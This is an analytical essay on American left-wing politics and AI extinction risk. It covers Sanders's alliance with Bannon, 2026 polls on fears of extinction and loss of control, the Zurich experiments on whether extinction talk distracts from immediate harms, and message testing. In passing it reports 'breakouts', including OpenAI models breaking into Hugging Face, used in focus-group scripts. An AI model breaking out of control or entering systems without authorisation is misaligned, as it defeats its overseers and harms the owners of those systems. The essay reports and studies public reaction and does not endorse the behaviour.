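Sanders, Casar, Weingarten and the AFL-CIO's Liz Shuler attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, as did Steve Bannon. Janssen (2026), in the left-leaning New Republic article *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, treats them as one of the odd partnerships that the backlash against AI has produced across the country. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck had signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

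The organizations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration are just as mixed. Besides the unions, they include Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, as well as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage. Groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign mainly about extinction, also support the declaration.

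Bannon is an awkward ally for progressives who say that AI threatens democracy, because he went to prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. He also favors mass deportation, so voters who share Ocasio-Cortez's fear of immigration agents using AI to watch people might wonder what he means by keeping humans in control.

Sanders can work with Republicans on AI risk without agreeing with them on other issues, as he has done before. In 2018 he and Mike Lee, a conservative Republican senator from Utah, tried to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. Both chambers passed their resolution the next year, but Trump vetoed it. If AI might kill everyone, refusing Republican votes for the sake of appearances would be hard to defend, and Sanders doesn't have enough votes in Congress without them.

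A more serious objection is that the alliance might win a ban on superintelligence without labor protections. Conservatives and progressives can agree on the ban, but Bannon's allies have no reason to support union contracts or public ownership of AI companies, and the declaration that they could all sign left out unions and wages. Progressives could still fight for labor protections separately and would be no worse off than before. The danger is greater if they give up their labor demands in advance to keep the coalition together.

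Conservatives are divided too. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Axios found similar calls from other Republicans. Vice President JD Vance, a leading possible candidate for 2028, suspects that AI executives' calls for regulation are a "Trojan horse" for shutting out smaller competitors, according to Stokel-Walker. Some left skeptics share that suspicion, while Sanders is on the same side as Bannon in the argument over extinction. When Sanders and Casar introduced their ban eight days after the assembly, Roll Call named no Republican sponsor.

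## What surveys and experiments show about left-leaning voters

In his December speech, Sanders talked about data centers and then said that Congress "must start listening to the American people", Giella reported. Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans said they would oppose data centers in their own area. Pollsters have also asked about extinction and loss of control. By September 2026, most Americans said these dangers worried them, liberals more than conservatives, but few voters had made the subject a priority.

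Pollsters seldom report on progressives separately. They sort people by party or by whether they call themselves liberal or conservative, so their figures cover a much larger group than the left of the Democratic Party.

### How many people fear extinction

Politico published the most quoted figure on September 16, about a week after Coxon announced his resignation. Giella reports that about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, puts the share who saw a real possibility of this at 63 percent. Respondents disagreed about whether the country should slow down to reduce the risk and perhaps fall behind its rivals, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over China.

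The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27 percent said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The two polls don't contradict each other, because someone who put the chance of extinction at one in five might call it a moderate risk without calling it likely.

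Softer wording gets more agreement. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Could potentially" includes very small chances, and people reasonably worry about some of those, as when they insure their houses against fire.

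The broadest agreement is on human control of AI. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 (AP-NORC, 2026). The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could give that answer without fearing extinction, for example because they want a doctor to check a chatbot's medical advice. In a YouGov poll months earlier, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't mention AI.

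| Pollster | Date (2026) | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May 29 to June 3 | Whether AI will make humanity extinct | 27% think it likely |
| Politico | Published September 16 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two in three see at least a moderate risk |
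| AP-NORC | September 24 to 28 | Whether government should keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The highest figures are also the latest, and OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation both came between the June poll and the September ones. But the wording of the questions also changed, so these polls can't show how much the events changed people's minds.

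### Liberals and conservatives

The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it barely changed, going from 45 percent to 44 percent.

Before 2026, people's politics barely predicted their views on AI. From 2021, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50 and 51 percent, according to a Pew Research Center survey reprinted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). That October, the website Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible harms from AI and found that their politics had no significant effect on how worried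 they were overall, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still found almost no gap in July 2026, when about 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. But in a September poll for The Economist, 53 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Wisconsin figures combine mild and strong worry, while the YouGov figures count only the strongest answer, so the parties may already have differed in July in how strongly they felt. In the March survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans feared that technology would end the human race, so some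 of the gap existed before the summer's breakouts.

The breakouts alone can't explain why it grew, because conservatives heard the same news. Trump's opposition to slowing down AI probably matters, because it gives his supporters a reason to play down the danger and his opponents a reason to take it seriously. Liberals have also heard Sanders, Casar and others on their own side give warnings that came mostly from technology executives in 2023. None of these polls can separate the two explanations. If Trump is the main reason, some liberals may lose interest under a Democratic president who wants to build AI quickly.

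Democrats and Republicans still mostly agree on the government's priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both wanted the government to protect workers. The sample included 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting people who lean toward each party, with margins of error of 4.3 and 4.7 points, so a difference of less than about six points between the parties could be chance. YouGov's 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives is too large to attribute to chance.

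Left skeptics who write for magazines such as Jacobin and Current Affairs thus seem to be in a minority among liberals, although people can say they are concerned without being very worried. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Frequent users may be more concerned because they read more news about AI. People can also worry about something because they know little about it, but the figures don't suggest that this fear would disappear if more people tried a chatbot.

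### When people have to choose

People can tell a pollster about several serious worries at once. In late September, about as many Americans wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries mainly about his own job and imagines self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night.

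Extinction from AI ranks much lower when surveys compare it with other risks. In YouGov's March survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development, roughly twice as many as feared the end of the human race. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) had asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The top answers were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent).

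In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but most of them did not consider AI a top political issue. Only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. They make up about a third of everyone who ranked AI that highly, which is not very different from the 27 percent among voters generally. Rounding makes this calculation rough, but it suggests that most people who cared a great deal about AI in June had reasons other than extinction.

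People who expect AI to cause human extinction may still vote on the price of groceries, because they expect the disaster to be far off or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Jain, who ran the poll, and a colleague think voters treat the danger as theoretical until it affects them. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it. Jain's poll has some evidence for this view on jobs. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI.

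When respondents to the Quinnipiac poll had to choose which concerned them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents. Merchant would probably agree with the majority. Still, 33 percent is a large share for an idea that many on the left regard as science fiction, and people who chose human misuse may fear autonomous agents almost as much.

The AFL-CIO spent four months surveying more than 1,200 workers, and Shuler announced some of the results at the National Press Club. According to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, 95 percent said that employers should not use AI to hire, fire or set pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. These results show strong support for the federation's policy on employers' use of AI among the workers it asked, but they don't show whether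 those workers also fear extinction, so a union leader who wanted to follow Weingarten would need to ask them.

Worried voters mostly want to slow AI down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47 percent of people chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac didn't offer a permanent ban on superintelligence as an option, so its poll doesn't measure support for the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced that month. The option chosen by the 30 percent is closest to the bill's pause, and some of the 47 percent might also accept a pause. Support for ordinary regulation is much wider. In the same poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety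 standards even if that slowed them down.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in October that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute campaigns for this approach, but later polls suggest that it did not need strongly leading questions to get this result.

### The Zurich experiments

None of these polls can settle whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, because someone who worries about both may be prone to worry in general. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments that avoided this problem by choosing at random who would read about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024.

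One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

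The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that is still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. Without that correction, at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of the hypotheses would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

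| What people rated | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale* | Not asked | +0.25 on a 5-point scale*, +0.31 on a 10-point scale |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale* | Not asked | +0.12 on a 5-point scale, +0.14 on a 10-point scale |
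| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not asked | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | +0.07 on a 10-point scale |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not asked | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | +0.11 on a 10-point scale |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the scale while the rest stayed put. The headlines therefore made people modestly more worried about extinction. Six of the seven numbers in the other three rows are positive, whereas they would be negative if the distraction argument were right.

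The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though this change narrowly missed statistical significance in the corrected test. The effect disappeared in June, when the researchers asked more people and had each rate every statement instead of one. The range calculated from the published June figures runs from a drop of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction of this kind is likely to be small. The paper's title is a little firmer than its data, which mostly show no consistent effect in either direction. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

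Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, even after reading about extinction.

Participants read only five headlines, once, and answered straight away. Voters in 2026 have heard about extinction for years, and repetition could have different effects. The control group read nothing, so part of the rise in concern about immediate harms might come from reading any bad news about AI. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced them by ideology and gender, but they were not a random sample of either country. The published article gives results for everyone together, not for liberals alone. The experiments also took place two years before the breakouts, when extinction was easier to dismiss. An extinction threat that seems real might draw more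 concern away from immediate harms.

### Testing campaign messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI they found most and least compelling. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, ran the test on October 20 and 21, 2025, with people from the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic wants the public to demand stronger AI regulation. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 screens of four messages and chose the most and least compelling on each screen, so they saw each message about three times.

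Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last overall. It ranked last or next to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth out of six.

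The method measures which messages people prefer, not whether each one works. A voter who finds the message about jobs very persuasive, the one about children almost as good and the one about extinction quite good will pick extinction as the least compelling every time it appears beside the other two. It will get a very low score even though it persuaded her. The results are a good guide for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but a poor guide to whether Sanders should drop extinction from an hour-long speech that already covers jobs.

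Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast things can grow and can't connect the danger with anything in their own lives. The first reason fits badly with the Zurich experiments, in which people who read about extinction became more worried about it. The third reason looks stronger. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, frightened viewers who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, but by 2025 no AI system had caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

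The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women, who reacted to a script as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard the story, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

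Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then telling the Hugging Face story, and then discussing catastrophe. Sanders used much the same order at his April panel, before the Hugging Face breakout. Participants supported the policies in the script, including a kill switch and federal testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies may therefore not need to mention extinction, but a ban on superintelligence is harder to justify without it.

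The firm's summary does not identify a client, and the firm itself described the script it tested against the safety message as full of weak arguments. The groups were too small to estimate percentages for the whole country. Engagious also changed more than one thing between rounds. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped by itself.

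Still, the liberals' reaction in the first round fits poorly with the marketing argument. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published in Futurism, presents the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings about the danger. Yet 74 percent of the adults in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in those leaders. Liberals may be treating the warnings as admissions. The warnings would be odd advertisements, because the people they convinced then wanted the government to regulate the product.

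Few of these tests help to judge Sanders's favorite argument, that a handful of billionaires are to blame. The inequality messages in the Seismic test did poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more than to any other theme. But Sanders's argument differs from a message about inequality because he names culprits. The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, asked voters about several strongly worded statements. One of the two most popular said that AI was working to "install a rich and powerful elite". It also said that AI worked against the working man and undermined the nation's ideals, so nobody can tell which part people liked. The institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 32 percent agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral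 obligation. Agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting on it. A proper test would give some Democrats Sanders's argument about billionaires, others a warning about control, and others both together, then see what each group was willing to do.

### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

The argument that fear of extinction distracts voters from immediate harms is probably wrong. The experiments found no consistent loss of concern about those harms, and the polls point the same way. In late September 2026, two weeks after the heaviest news coverage that extinction had ever received, Americans were about as likely to want protection for workers as to want AI kept under control. That poll has no earlier figure for comparison, so there may have been a small decline in concern about jobs, but the public clearly hasn't forgotten about them.

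The distraction argument is stronger for things in fixed supply. A person can worry more about everything, but a newspaper has one front page and a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days. If a hearing on rogue AI replaces one on hiring software, voters may be just as worried about hiring software as before and still get no law against its abuses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, treats the Zurich study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. It cites other researchers who think that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms harder to see.

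That version of the argument still needs a causal link. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps between them. Even if investment in AI has grown and this draws attention from the harm AI does now, talk of extinction may not have caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time. The paper gives more weight to the worry about executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves. It concedes that this tactic can distract from current harms, but executives can use it without mentioning extinction.

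Legislators' own work gives mixed evidence on whether attention to AI's dangers displaces attention to jobs. Sanders's March bill dealt with jobs and safety together, and his September bill dealt almost only with dangerous systems. But he proposed the wealth fund in between, and Casar kept talking about unemployment after they announced the ban. Defining superintelligence also takes staff time away from issues such as warehouse quotas, though that is harder to see than a change in bills.

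The time Congress spends on AI may also not be fixed. The breakouts and Coxon's resignation brought in politicians who had said little about AI before, and a committee that begins by asking about rogue agents may go on to ask about layoffs. Counting the hearings, news stories and foundation grants on each kind of harm before and after September 2026 would test this. If the count for jobs and discrimination fell while the count for extinction rose, the skeptics would have a good case, even if every voter still worried about both.
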